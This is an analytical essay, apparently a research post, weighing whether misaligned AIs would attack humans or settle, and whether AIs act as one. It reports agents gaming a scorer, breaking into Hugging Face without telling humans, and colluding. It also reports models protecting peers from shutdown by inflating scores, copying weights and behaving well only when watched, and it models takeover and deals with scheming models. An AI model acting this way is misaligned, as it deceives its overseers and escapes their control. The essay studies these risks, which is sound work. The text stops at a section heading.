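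Humans already exist and can negotiate. In a deal, the early model could show how it had deceived its developers, report security flaws, stop sabotaging research, or reveal the signals its copies use to collude. Both sides could gain a lot. Suppose that without a deal, humans have a 50% chance of staying in control, the later AI has 49%, and the early one has 1%. With the early AI's help, the human chance rises to 80%. If humans promise it 5% of whatever they keep, its expected share of the total rises from 1% to 4%, and theirs rises from 50% to 76%.

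This bargain is so good because a successor is coming, which leaves the early AI with little to lose and gives humans a reason to want its help. The same pressure that leads to desperate attacks in the forum essay's model here makes the AI willing to help for little in return. Whether an AI would attack or make a deal depends largely on whether it believes humans will keep their side of the deal.

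In the example, the early AI should accept if it thinks there is at least a 25% chance that humans will keep their promise. If it would otherwise get 1% of the total and thinks the chance is 10%, humans have to offer it 10% of the total. If it thinks the chance is 1%, they would have to offer everything. Raising the offer may not work, though. Redwood Research points out that an implausibly generous promise is itself a reason for doubt.

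### Obstacles to early deals

Humans give AIs many reasons to doubt what they are told. Developers routinely put models in invented situations to see how they behave, and can train false beliefs into them. An offer to pay a model for confessing looks much like another test. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research told Transformer that developers are especially tempted to trick AIs into revealing misalignment, which makes AIs wary of real offers. An AI with expert knowledge of AI research might know how hard a piece of evidence would be to fake, but the deals are supposed to be offered to models before they become very capable.

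*Agenda* raised the obstacle that an AI has to reveal itself to bargain. This applies here too, but it should worry an AI less if its developer is about to replace it anyway. To accept a deal, the AI still has to expect that someone will pay it after it has stopped being useful, even though it can't own property or sue.

Redwood Research proposes a foundation whose trustees would hold money for particular AIs, so that an AI would have to trust the foundation rather than the company. Most of the money would stay in reserve until better tools could establish, from stored records, whether the AI had kept its side of the bargain. This delay wouldn't appeal to an AI that strongly prefers immediate rewards. Small payments that the AI could spend at once would require less trust, but would give it less reason to cooperate.

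A company also cannot promise everything a misaligned AI might want. It could more easily satisfy an AI that wants computing time for its favourite tasks than one that wants a share of the distant future. No group of employees has the authority to grant such a share, and later governments might not honour the promise. The 5% figure in the example above therefore assumes a buyer who can deliver what the AI wants, and there may not be one.

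Humans face a risk too, because they can check only some of what an AI offers in a deal. They can confirm a hidden security flaw if the AI demonstrates it. It's much harder to tell whether an AI has stopped holding back in safety research or has given up on an attack. An AI whose goals differ from one context to another might not keep an agreement even if it accepted sincerely. And a standing offer of money for evidence of scheming could, as Transformer notes, encourage an AI to scheme and save the evidence.

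The little experimental evidence there is concerns a much milder conflict. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic, an AI developer, gave the model Claude 3 Opus the chance to object to tasks instead of deceiving the experimenters. In some versions they added a donation of up to $4,000 to causes the model chose. According to Transformer, Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering to take its objection to Fish, who works on model welfare at Anthropic. This is evidence that a model may respond to an alternative to deception, but we can infer little from it about whether an AI with a real chance of seizing power would give up that chance for payment.

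Time may be the hardest constraint on deals. While a company can fully control a model, it gets the model's work without offering anything in return. Once a model is strong enough to take over, whatever the company can credibly offer may be too little. Deals help only between these two points, and if AI improves in sudden jumps, that period could be very short or never occur. In Redwood Research's story it lasts at most nine months, during which the company would have to discover what the model wants, convince it that the offer is real, and use its help before deploying the next model. An early attack requires none of these steps, and an AI that expects to be replaced and has heard no offer it believes could still prefer a 1% chance of success to getting nothing.

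## How much weaker a war would leave an AI, and who could exploit it

Nobody can yet measure the AI's chance of keeping its holdings after a war (w) or after a settlement (v), but both depend largely on timing. A war might delay the AI's defences by several months, and w would then depend partly on whether any rival could attack during that time.

### A race between attack and defence

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this race in their draft on the polarity problem. The leader is the first AI able to attack or defend itself, and the laggard gets there later. The outcome depends on three lengths of time:

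- **Attack time** is how long an AI needs to prepare and carry out an attack that permanently disables an opponent with no defence in place.
- **Defence time** is how long it needs to put a defence in place.
- **Lag** is how far the laggard is behind the leader.

The laggard's attack is ready after the lag plus the attack time, and it succeeds if that total is less than the leader's defence time. The leader's attack succeeds if the attack time is less than the lag plus the laggard's defence time.

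Suppose an attack takes 3 months to prepare, the laggard is 4 months behind, and the leader needs 6 months to build its defence. The laggard's attack is ready in month 7, a month too late. If a war with humans delays the leader's defence until month 8, the laggard can attack before it is ready. But if the war also delays the laggard by two months, its attack isn't ready until month 9, which is again too late.

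A war therefore exposes the leader only if it delays the leader more than the rival behind it. With these numbers, a war that delays only the leader changes the outcome if the rival is between three and five months behind. A closer rival would have won without the war, and a more distant one would be too late even with it.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also treat the three times as uncertain, so the outcome becomes a probability. The table assumes that each time has a standard deviation of one month and that the laggard always attacks. As before, the leader has a 95% chance of defeating humans, and the war destroys 5% of the prize.

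| Case | Leader's defence ready | Laggard's attack ready | Leader's chance of keeping its holdings | Most humans could obtain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement | Month 6 | Month 7 | 72% | – |
| War delays the leader by two months | Month 8 | Month 7 | 28% | 65% |
| War delays both by two months | Month 8 | Month 9 | 72% | 9.75% |
| War gives the leader hardware that speeds up its defence by a month | Month 5 | Month 7 | 88% | No settlement possible |

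If the laggard were eight months behind, a two-month delay would lower the leader's chance only from 99.8% to 96%, and humans could get about 13%.

### Why the leader might not be exposed at all

A leader exposed under these numbers could also disable the laggard first. The leader's attack takes 3 months, and if the laggard needs 6 months to build a defence, that defence won't be ready until month 10. Whenever both AIs have the same attack and defence times, a leader that the laggard could defeat could have defeated the laggard first. So an AI worried about exposure might deal with its rival before turning on humans.

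Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give some reasons why an AI might not attack its rivals. It may be unsure whether it is the leader. If its attack fails, other AIs might retaliate or stop trading with it. And if it has several rivals, it has to divide its resources among them and defeat every one. If it has an independent 90% chance of defeating each of five rivals, it has only a 59% chance of defeating them all. An AI weakened by a war with humans is therefore more plausibly exposed to rivals if it has many than if it has one.

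The leader could also finish its defence before it attacks humans. In the model, a completed defence stops all later attacks, so after month 6 the leader could fight humans without any added risk from the laggard. A war would leave the leader exposed after that only if it damaged existing defences or if those defences needed constant work.

Computer security suggests that defences need constant work. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws on its own. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the model's release, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Many of those flaws had presumably been there for years, and defences that had been adequate against older attackers no longer were against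 a new one.

Defence also becomes more effective as the defender devotes more resources to it. Suppose a system has ten flaws and an attacker finds one of them at random. The chance that the defender has already repaired that flaw is 10% if it has repaired one of the ten, and 80% if it has repaired eight. A war that halved the leader's repairs from eight flaws to four would cut its chance of stopping the attack from 80% to 40%, even if humans had not damaged its data centres.

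A laggard that could exploit this weakness might still hold back. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think laggards will rarely attack, because the leader may strike first and catch them without a defence. But a leader that is busy fighting humans may be less able to strike first, so the laggard might take risks it would avoid in peacetime.

The model leaves out bargaining between AIs and lets each AI act only once. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also advise against applying it to a war between AIs and humans, which they expect to resemble a conventional war more than a cyberattack. In the example above, the war with humans matters only because it causes delay.

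### Short wars with long delays

A war can delay an AI for much longer than the fighting lasts. An AI might defeat humans in an afternoon and then have nobody left to run the power stations or replace broken chips. Until AIs can do all of this work themselves, a quick victory over the people who do it could delay the AI more than a longer war that left them at their jobs.

A data centre the AI seizes is useful only once it has power and software the AI can trust, so the AI might spend a few months weaker than it was before the war and then become stronger than it was. Whether the war made the AI safer therefore depends on how far ahead it looks.

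Suppose the AI has a 1% chance each month of losing everything to a rival after a settlement. After a war, the monthly risk is 8% for four months, while it repairs the damage, and then 0.25%, because it has taken over human resources. Over the first year, its chance of surviving is 89% after a settlement and 70% after a war. Over five years, it is 55% after a settlement and 62% after a war. An AI that cares mainly about the next year would concede up to 28.5% of the prize to avoid fighting, while one that looks five years ahead would reject any settlement humans would offer.

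In this example, the AIs that exposure fails to deter are those with long-term goals, which many writers expect to be the most dangerous. The result would reverse if rivals could also take over human resources during the four months of weakness, because the AI would then end that period with no advantage over them.

### How close today's systems are

The best available figures on lag compare closed models, which users can reach only through the developer, with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of general ability, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

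The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka published newer figures in December 2026 in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* For each open-weight model, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model had appeared.

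The gap in hacking ability would matter more in a conflict, and it seems to be larger. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, estimates that these models trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a closed model from February on short tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model from November 2025. AISI treats the long attack as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, but a war would probably depend more on long operations than on short tasks.

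A model's lag also depends on which ability is compared. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, agreed that GLM-5.2 was similar to a model from February at hacking, but found it similar overall to one from December 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the hacking gap for the newer GLM-5.3 at six to seven months. Epoch used a different measure from AISI, so the two figures don't show that the gap had widened since July.

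The gap may widen, however. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported in late November that Chinese developers were losing access to rented chips in other Asian countries, and that their models might fall up to nine months behind.

The leading closed models are much closer together. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 held first place on Epoch AI's index for about a year, but the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. By Epoch AI's count, OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months. Because these figures are for models rather than companies, some of the changes may be a company replacing its own leading model.

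With the attack and defence times used earlier, a rival seven weeks behind would defeat the leader with or without a war. A rival 93 days behind would succeed only after a war, and one 177 days behind would be too late even then. But those attack and defence times were invented. If an attack took six days and a defence three, a rival 93 days behind could succeed only if the war delayed the leader's defence by more than 96 days. So the faster AIs can attack and defend themselves, the more a lead of a few months protects the leader.

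### What the gap between released models leaves out

These figures don't measure what an AI could do in a conflict. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A misaligned AI might be one of those private models, and so might its most dangerous rival. The gap between public models could then be larger or smaller than the gap between the two AIs, depending on which developer's private model was further ahead of its public one.

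The figures also compare single models, but an AI's strength in a war would depend on how many instances it could run. In AISI's tests, one long attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, so one attempt with Opus costs as much as 71 with DeepSeek. Extra attempts don't help if they all get stuck at the same step, and DeepSeek did worse than a less capable closed model released seven months before it. In a war, an AI would also need chips and electricity, which low prices wouldn't provide if someone else controlled them.

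Laggards may also depend on the leader for their progress. One way is through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese developers are widely believed to have relied on distillation, though several of them dispute this. If the belief is true, a war that cut off access to the leader's outputs would slow the laggards just when they had an opportunity to attack.

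A weaker system can use what the leaders publish. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Publishing a fix also shows others where the flaw was. If an AI and its human opponents spent a war exposing flaws in each other's systems and repairing their own, a rival months behind could need much less time to prepare an attack.

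General scores can also hide weaknesses. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind by Raschka's measure when it came out, but The Decoder reports that it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive hacking in a joint British and American test. Hacking tests also omit much of what would matter in a war, since AISI's simulated networks have no defenders who fight back. An older model that ran an army's supply system might be more dangerous to a weakened AI than a newer one on a rented server.

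These gaps are between tools that people use. None of the tests shows whether GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro would take advantage of another AI's losses unless someone told it to.

### Human-aligned AIs after a human defeat

The earlier example of a human-aligned rival, with v at 0.95 and w at 0.5, assumed that the aligned AI was certain to survive the humans' defeat. Humans could then obtain up to 52.5% of the prize. If the aligned AI has a 50% chance of surviving, and the misaligned AI is otherwise as safe as after a settlement, the limit falls to 31%. With a 20% chance, it falls to 18%.

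Even if aligned AIs survived most wars, they might survive few of the wars that humans lost, which are the ones that matter here. An aligned AI that fought for humans would be one of the attacker's main targets, and the attacker would be much more likely to win if it destroyed that AI early.

A rival AI's hardware could survive a war even if its operators don't. It would still need people to supply its data centre with electricity and spare parts, and those people might be dead or working for the winner. It would also need someone to give it orders. Developers generally want an aligned AI to shut down when its legitimate operators tell it to, and a defeated government might give that order as part of its surrender. An AI that reliably obeys such orders would be less of a threat to the attacker after the war.

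Britain keeps a nuclear-armed submarine at sea with a sealed letter from the prime minister telling the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Humans could similarly try to prepare an aligned AI to fight on without them by giving it a hidden data centre, its own power supply and standing orders. But humans couldn't easily stop such an AI, and if they were wrong about its goals, they would have armed another misaligned AI.

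Copies of open-weight models would be harder to destroy. AISI points out that once a developer releases a model, anyone can keep a copy and run it unmonitored. Some copies would probably survive almost any war, but they would be months behind the attacker and would have to run on whatever chips it had not destroyed. People can also remove the safeguards, so not every surviving copy would be on the human side.

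Aligned AIs may also be somewhat slower than misaligned ones. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention an alignment tax, a loss of ability from the extra constraints on an aligned system. In the example with a four-month lag, an aligned laggard could defeat the leader after a war because its attack was ready in month 7, one month before the leader's defence in month 8. If its constraints delayed the attack by a month or more, the attack would come too late.

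An aligned AI in a country that stayed out of the war is a better candidate to exploit the misaligned AI's weakness. It would keep its operators as well as its hardware, and the misaligned AI couldn't remove it without starting another war. This prospect is a deterrent only if the misaligned AI would be fighting some humans and not all of them, because an attack on everyone at once would leave no neutral country for the aligned AI to run in.

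### What wars between states show

If wars made the winners easier to attack, there should be some evidence of it in the history of wars between states. Gallop's data on disputes don't show whether outsiders joined to exploit a weakened state, so they can't provide that evidence. A direct test would compare states that had just won wars with similar states that had stayed at peace, and count how many in each group were attacked by a third state over the next few years.

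Even that test could mislead, because governments that expect a neighbour to take advantage of a war have a reason to avoid it. The states that do fight would then be those with little to fear from outsiders, and the records would contain few opportunistic attacks because the threat of them had deterred more vulnerable states from fighting. Single cases can't show how common such attacks are either, but they do show how a war can expose the winner and whether the attacker took that into account.

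The Byzantine and Persian empires fought from 602 to 628. Persia conquered Syria, Palestine and Egypt, but had to give them back after the Byzantine emperor Heraclius invaded Mesopotamia. Within six years of the war's end, Arab armies that had recently united under Islam were attacking both empires. The Byzantines lost the same provinces again but survived, while the Persian empire had collapsed by 651.

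Heraclius's victory only recovered what his empire had held before the war, so he had no gains to make up for 26 years of losses. The war wasn't the only cause of what followed, since Persia also suffered a civil war and an epidemic. The state that would profit from the war didn't exist when the fighting began, so neither empire could have counted it as a rival. An AI might similarly overlook a successor that nobody had built yet.

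In China, the danger was obvious in advance. In the early 1930s, Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government wanted to destroy the Communists before it fought Japan, and it accepted humiliating truces with Japan in the meantime. This resembles the argument that rivals give a misaligned AI a reason to settle with humans, although Chiang was weaker than Japan and the AI would be stronger than humans. The policy ended after one of Chiang's generals kidnapped him in December 1936 to make him stop fighting the Communists and resist Japan.

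Japan launched a full invasion the following July. The Nationalists lost many of their best troops, while the Communists expanded behind Japanese lines from tens of thousands of soldiers to around 900,000 by their own count. Japan surrendered in 1945, and four years later the Communists controlled mainland China. Historians disagree about how much the war with Japan contributed to the Communist victory. The Nationalists still had the larger army in 1946, but they also had runaway inflation, and the Soviet occupation of Manchuria helped the Communists get weapons there.

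In the Spanish conquest of Mexico, by contrast, the invader won even though a rival attacked him during the war. Hernán Cortés had invaded in 1519 in defiance of Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba. In 1520, while Cortés was in the Aztec capital, Velázquez sent a larger force to arrest him. Cortés left part of his army there, defeated the newcomers in a night attack and persuaded most of them to join him. While he was away, the men he had left massacred Aztec nobles, and the city rose and drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses. Cortés still took the city the next year, with the help of smallpox and tens of thousands of indigenous allies.

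Rivalry with Velázquez probably made Cortés more determined to conquer. He would have faced punishment for disobedience if he had gone home, but a conquest gave him something to offer the king, who made him governor in 1522. In the model's terms, his w was higher than his v. Many of his allies joined him because they feared the Aztecs more than the Spaniards. Similarly, rival governments might each rely on their own AI despite distrusting it, because they distrust the other side's AI even more.

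In Peru, the conquerors lost to one another. Francisco Pizarro's side defeated and executed his former partner Diego de Almagro in 1538, and Almagro's followers murdered Pizarro three years later. The Incas had besieged the Spaniards in Cuzco in 1536 and came close to winning, but they never recovered their empire, and Spain captured their last stronghold in 1572. Each conqueror was vulnerable to the other, but this didn't help the Incas, because it hadn't stopped either man from attacking them.

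All of these wars lasted for years, and the armies could replace their losses only by recruiting and training more people. An AI can copy itself onto any suitable chip, so it might recover as fast as it could obtain hardware. The Spaniards' technological lead over the Aztecs and Incas had built up over centuries, whereas a leading AI might be only weeks ahead of its rivals. The Spanish cases are therefore better evidence about what happens to the weaker side when its opponents are divided than about how safe the winner would be from other AIs.

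## Whether AI systems act as one in practice

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack it or to work together. Nearly all, and perhaps all, were instances of two OpenAI models. The attack is therefore good evidence of how instances of one developer's models treat each other, but not of how they would treat another developer's systems.

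The most detailed account of their behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning.

### How the agents cooperated

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data. The test's designers estimate that this is impossible for 30–40% of the programs. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some of those with impossible tasks found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. In about five days, roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

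The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without using the intended flaw. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their records and fail any agent that had cheated, and hundreds of them joined projects to fool it. The main organiser of these projects had the same task as the agent that started the message board, but a much larger budget left. It took over that agent's notes and handed out work. METR picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received assignments that traced back to the organiser.

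The agents named owners for shared files, set up mailboxes and let one another pause or veto actions. These rules sometimes failed. One agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead. Another accidentally posted under a different agent's name, and some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically. A signature proves who wrote a message, but AIs that had to divide the spoils of a war would also need to know whether the writer would keep its promises.

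Some agents tried to get information for the others by running experiments that, if they went wrong, would almost certainly make the agent running them fail its own task. Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left or had already seen their flag by cheating, since those agents thought they were unlikely to pass. One of them still had a very large budget and hesitated, then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agreed, tried to delay by two hours, and seems to have gone ahead after a colleague pressed it to honour its commitment. But the agent that had invented one of these experiments deleted its own version minutes before submitting, because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit.

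### Who joined the attack and who stayed out

The attack grew out of the search for information about the scorer. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them joined, though some may have done so only briefly. So most of the 500 or so agents that never took part were probably not running at the time.

METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators had no time to check the classifications closely.

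| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group, or returning favours | 21 |

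Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One decided that it was malicious and kept away. Another went on using stolen access but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the others whether it could email a researcher to request data, and dropped the idea when an agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). The agent that vetoed it had apparently found the first working Hugging Face login details.

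None of the agents alerted a human. A search of all the records found between three and six that considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't their task, others saw no easy way to do it, and some raised their concerns on the message board instead. If each of about 1,200 agents had an independent 0.25% chance of reporting the others, there would be only about a 5% chance that none did. Even 0.25% is far below the 5% chance per agent in the earlier example of informers. But these agents had no offer of a reward and no obvious person to tell, and instances of the same model don't decide independently. The result suggests that humans shouldn't rely on spontaneous reports, but it is weaker evidence about what agents would do if humans offered rewards for information.

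METR also relied heavily on a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the records and report on them, although instances of Sol made up about 5% of the attackers. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's software as routine testing. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

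### A shared goal or the same task

Each agent was trying to get a passing score, and one agent's passing did not make it harder for the others to pass. Any number of agents could use a trick for fooling the scorer once one of them had found it. They could therefore cooperate without dividing anything. If AIs defeated humans, they would have to divide chips, land and electricity, and whatever one took would be unavailable to the rest.

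The self-sacrifice is harder to explain if each agent cared only about its own score. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing and could run an experiment that would destroy that chance but raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. The group would gain 3 expected passes and lose 0.02. A selfish agent would still refuse unless it expected something in return, and METR found very few explicit trades. METR also didn't notice agents free-riding on the others' work. At least some agents acted as if other agents' scores mattered to them.

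The agents might also have been following instructions. One researcher pointed out that their training had included collaborating with other agents in certain cases, and agents that reached the message board found requests and assignments waiting for them. An agent that treats another agent's message as an instruction may behave much like one that shares the other agent's goal. Their behaviour would differ if the other agent asked for something that damaged the goal, or if nobody was giving instructions. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

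The records also do not show how the agents would have behaved after success, when wartime allies might turn on one another, because the group never got that far. All the main coordinators of the attack had stopped running by early on 12 July, probably because something external stopped them, and the group had not found a general way past the scorer.

The agents did, however, treat their weakest members differently, pressing those that could no longer pass to give up what they had left for everyone else. A single actor would do the same with a damaged part of itself, but an instance that wanted its own share of the winnings would be no better off than if a rival had taken that share. An AI that expected its fellow instances to treat it this way after a war would not feel safe just because they shared its weights.

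### Protecting another model

Potter and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model would save another agent from shutdown. The model either evaluated the other agent's work, with shutdown as the penalty for a poor result, or managed files on a server that held the agent's weights. Potter's team looked for four kinds of misbehaviour:

- inflating the agent's score;
- switching off the shutdown mechanism;
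- behaving well only when the model thought someone was monitoring it;
- copying the agent's weights to another server.

The model also had access to a record of how the two agents had worked together, with a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication posted on LessWrong, repeated the tests that had given statistically significant results. It used one model from each of five developers: GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. The models tended to protect the other agent even when the record was poor, and more so when it was good. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original rates. Gemini's differed by more than 20 points, and Potter's team also got different results when it reran Gemini with the same set-up. The replication gives its sample as 50 runs per condition in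 the text but 100 in a table. It claims to confirm only the direction of the effect.

The replication also tested four models with a human employee, who would be fired for a low score, in place of the AI colleague. The models protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. If AIs sided with one another because they were AIs, they should have protected the AI more. But no model in this test had to choose between an AI and a human, as it might in a war. Potter's team has separately studied a forced choice between an AI peer and a human partner, which is closer to what a war might involve.

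The results also depend on how much a model reasons before it acts. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more protective and GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less so, while Kimi K3 showed no consistent pattern. Smaller Qwen3.5 models generally protected their peers more, though the trend was uneven. One difficulty with the smallest model was that it looked up the record in only about 46% of runs until the researchers added a one-sentence reminder, which raised the figure to 99%.

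These comparisons don't show whether models are more loyal to their own developer's systems, because they varied the other agent's record and whether it was human, not who had built it. They also only partly support Barnett's argument that AIs would distrust one that had robbed humans. The models gave less protection to an agent that had been a poor partner to them, but Barnett's argument requires them to distrust an agent because of how it treated someone else.

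### Collusion between models

An agent can also help another at the expense of the people it works for. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which language model agents colluded when they had an incentive or a channel for it. In some, they hid messages in ordinary communication. Simpler learning algorithms had already learned to set collusive prices in simulated markets without being told to.

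Market experiments are useful here because the sellers are rivals that can gain by cooperating against their customers. According to *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (2025), language-model agents divided up a market without communicating about it or being instructed to. They were playing a Cournot game, in which each seller chooses how much to produce and the total determines the price.

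An example shows why the sellers would want to divide the market, and why each would be tempted to cheat. Suppose two sellers with no costs serve two identical towns, and the price in each town is 100 minus the total quantity sold there.

1. If both sell in both towns, each supplies about 33 units per town at a price of about 33, and earns about 2,222 in all.
2. If each keeps to one town, it supplies 50 units at a price of 50 and earns 2,500. Customers pay more.
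3. If one seller keeps its own town and also sells 25 units in the other's, the price there falls to 25. The intruder earns 3,125 and the other seller 1,250.

Sellers that keep to their own towns exploit their customers but refrain from exploiting each other. AIs that had defeated humans would need to show the same restraint toward each other to be safe from one another. But a seller that loses one round of a repeated game can retaliate in the next, while an AI that lost its data centres after a war might be unable to. Restraint in a market therefore doesn't show that rivals would leave a weakened AI alone.

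Whether experimenters told the agents to collude also matters. *Colosseum* (2026), a method for auditing groups of agents, compares the collusion that the prompts call for with the collusion in the agents' conversations and actions. Collusion is "unprompted" if it appears when the prompts don't call for it, and "collusion on paper" if the prompts call for it but it has almost no effect on what the agents do.

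The message board fits the first description if only the test instructions count, since they did not mention attacking Hugging Face and required each agent to use the intended flaw. It fits less well if the assignments that agents later gave each other also count. The agents' success also varied by aim. They made real progress in the attack on Hugging Face, but their plan to fool the scorer had not worked by the end of the period METR studied.

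*Sticky Collusion* (2026) examines whether collusion outlasts the incentive for it, and what happens when one partner is replaced. It uses three models from different developers: GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Two agents can communicate before submitting verdicts on each other's work, and the rules require each to base its verdict on the other's complete log. A judge model then checks whether the agents agreed to accept each other's work. An agreement counts only if both agents commit, either by exchanging promises or by agreeing on a common rule.

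It matters whether a coalition of AIs would outlast its victory over humans, because humans could obtain far less from one that would. If AIs kept to an agreement after the incentive for it was gone, that would be some evidence that they keep cooperating from habit. But an agent may lose nothing by approving a partner's work, whereas it would give up a large gain by leaving a weakened partner's data centres alone.

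### Goals that change with the situation

Asking whether AIs are one actor or several rivals assumes that each has a stable goal. A model might instead pursue different goals under different prompts. Two instances might behave differently even in the same situation, or one instance's aims might change over time. Which instances were on the same side would then depend on what they were doing, so the model would be neither a single actor nor a fixed set of rivals.

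The agents on the message board showed some of this variation. Most joined the attack, but at least one refused, even though nearly all ran on the same model. The agent that objected to sending an email was apparently helping with a break-in, which suggests that its scruples depended on the kind of action. These differences did not prevent an attack, because enough agents wanted the same thing for a few days. But they would make it harder to predict what the agents would do with anything they won.

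Inconsistent goals can affect the choice between war and settlement even when no other developer's AI is a threat. Let s be the chance that whoever later controls the AI's resources will still pursue its present goal. This chance may differ after a war and after a settlement. The AI values a victory at p(1 − d)·w·s, using the postwar value of s, and a share x at x·v·s, using the value of s after a settlement. If the two values of s are equal, s cancels out and does not affect the smallest share the AI will accept.

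A war might change the AI's goals more than a settlement would, because its instances would receive new tasks, work for long periods without supervision and perhaps undergo further training. Suppose w and v are both 0.9, and s is 0.9 after a settlement but 0.6 after a war. The AI would then accept as little as 0.9025 × 0.6/0.9, or about 60% of the prize, and humans could obtain up to 40%. But if humans could retrain the AI after a settlement, s might be 0.6 after a settlement and 0.9 after a war. The AI would demand about 135% of the prize, so no settlement would be possible.

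All this assumes that the AI can foresee such changes and cares about them. A model that acts only on its current prompt has no reason to consider the goals of later instances. It might attack or cooperate because of a detail in its instructions, and offering it a better long-term settlement would make no difference.

### Training successive models to differ

Developers could try to keep a misaligned model and its successor from having the same goals by training them differently. The smallest change would be to reorder the training data. Suppose a model goes through five training environments, acquires its goals in the first, and afterwards behaves as its trainers want only to protect those goals. Starting the next model in a different environment might then give it different goals. However, developers already randomise the order in many training runs, and the same data could still produce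 the same goals.

Developers could make a larger change by rewriting the data that shape a model's character, while aiming for a broadly similar result. They could also adopt a different training method, perhaps from another company. These changes would cost more, and an unfamiliar method might introduce faults that developers had learned to avoid in the old one. A cheaper option is to train small, deliberately different models that the developers never intend to release. Researchers could study these for signs of scheming or use them to check the main model's work.

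The earlier example of a deal with an early AI illustrates the benefit. Without a deal, humans had a 50% chance of staying in control, a later AI had a 49% chance of taking control, and the early AI had a 1% chance. The early AI's help raised the humans' chance to 80%. Suppose the later AI's chance then falls to 20% and the early AI's falls to zero.

1. If the later AI has a 30% chance of sharing the early one's goals, the early AI expects 1% + 0.3 × 49%, or 15.7% of the total, without a deal.
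2. With a deal, it still expects 0.3 × 20%, or 6%, from a takeover by the later AI. Humans have to make up the other 9.7%, so they must promise it about 12% of whatever they keep.
3. If different training cuts the chance of shared goals to 5%, the same calculation gives about 3%.

Training an AI's successor differently could let humans offer the early AI much less for its help. But if the early AI doesn't believe the offer, the different training could also give it a stronger reason to attack before it is replaced. Humans would therefore want to make a credible offer before telling a model that its successor will have different goals.

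The evidence on whether different training would produce different goals is indirect, and some of it is discouraging. In *Peer preservation in LLMs*, models from five developers all favoured their peers, although the companies trained them separately. The models may have had different goals, but the result shows that separate training doesn't guarantee different behaviour. On the message board, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also cooperated with agents running on OpenAI's research model, and a shared task was apparently enough for them to do so.

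The replication also tested one small open model, OLMo-3-7B, after each of three successive training stages. The combined rate for the four kinds of misbehaviour hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.5% and then 15.1%. But between the first stage and the last, the rate at which the model copied weights to another server fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while the rate at which it behaved well only under monitoring rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. A developer that measured only one of these behaviours might conclude that training had changed the model's goals when it had mainly changed how the model acted on them. However, all three stages came from a single model. A better test would train several models from the start on different data and compare them in many situations.

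### Agents with something to lose

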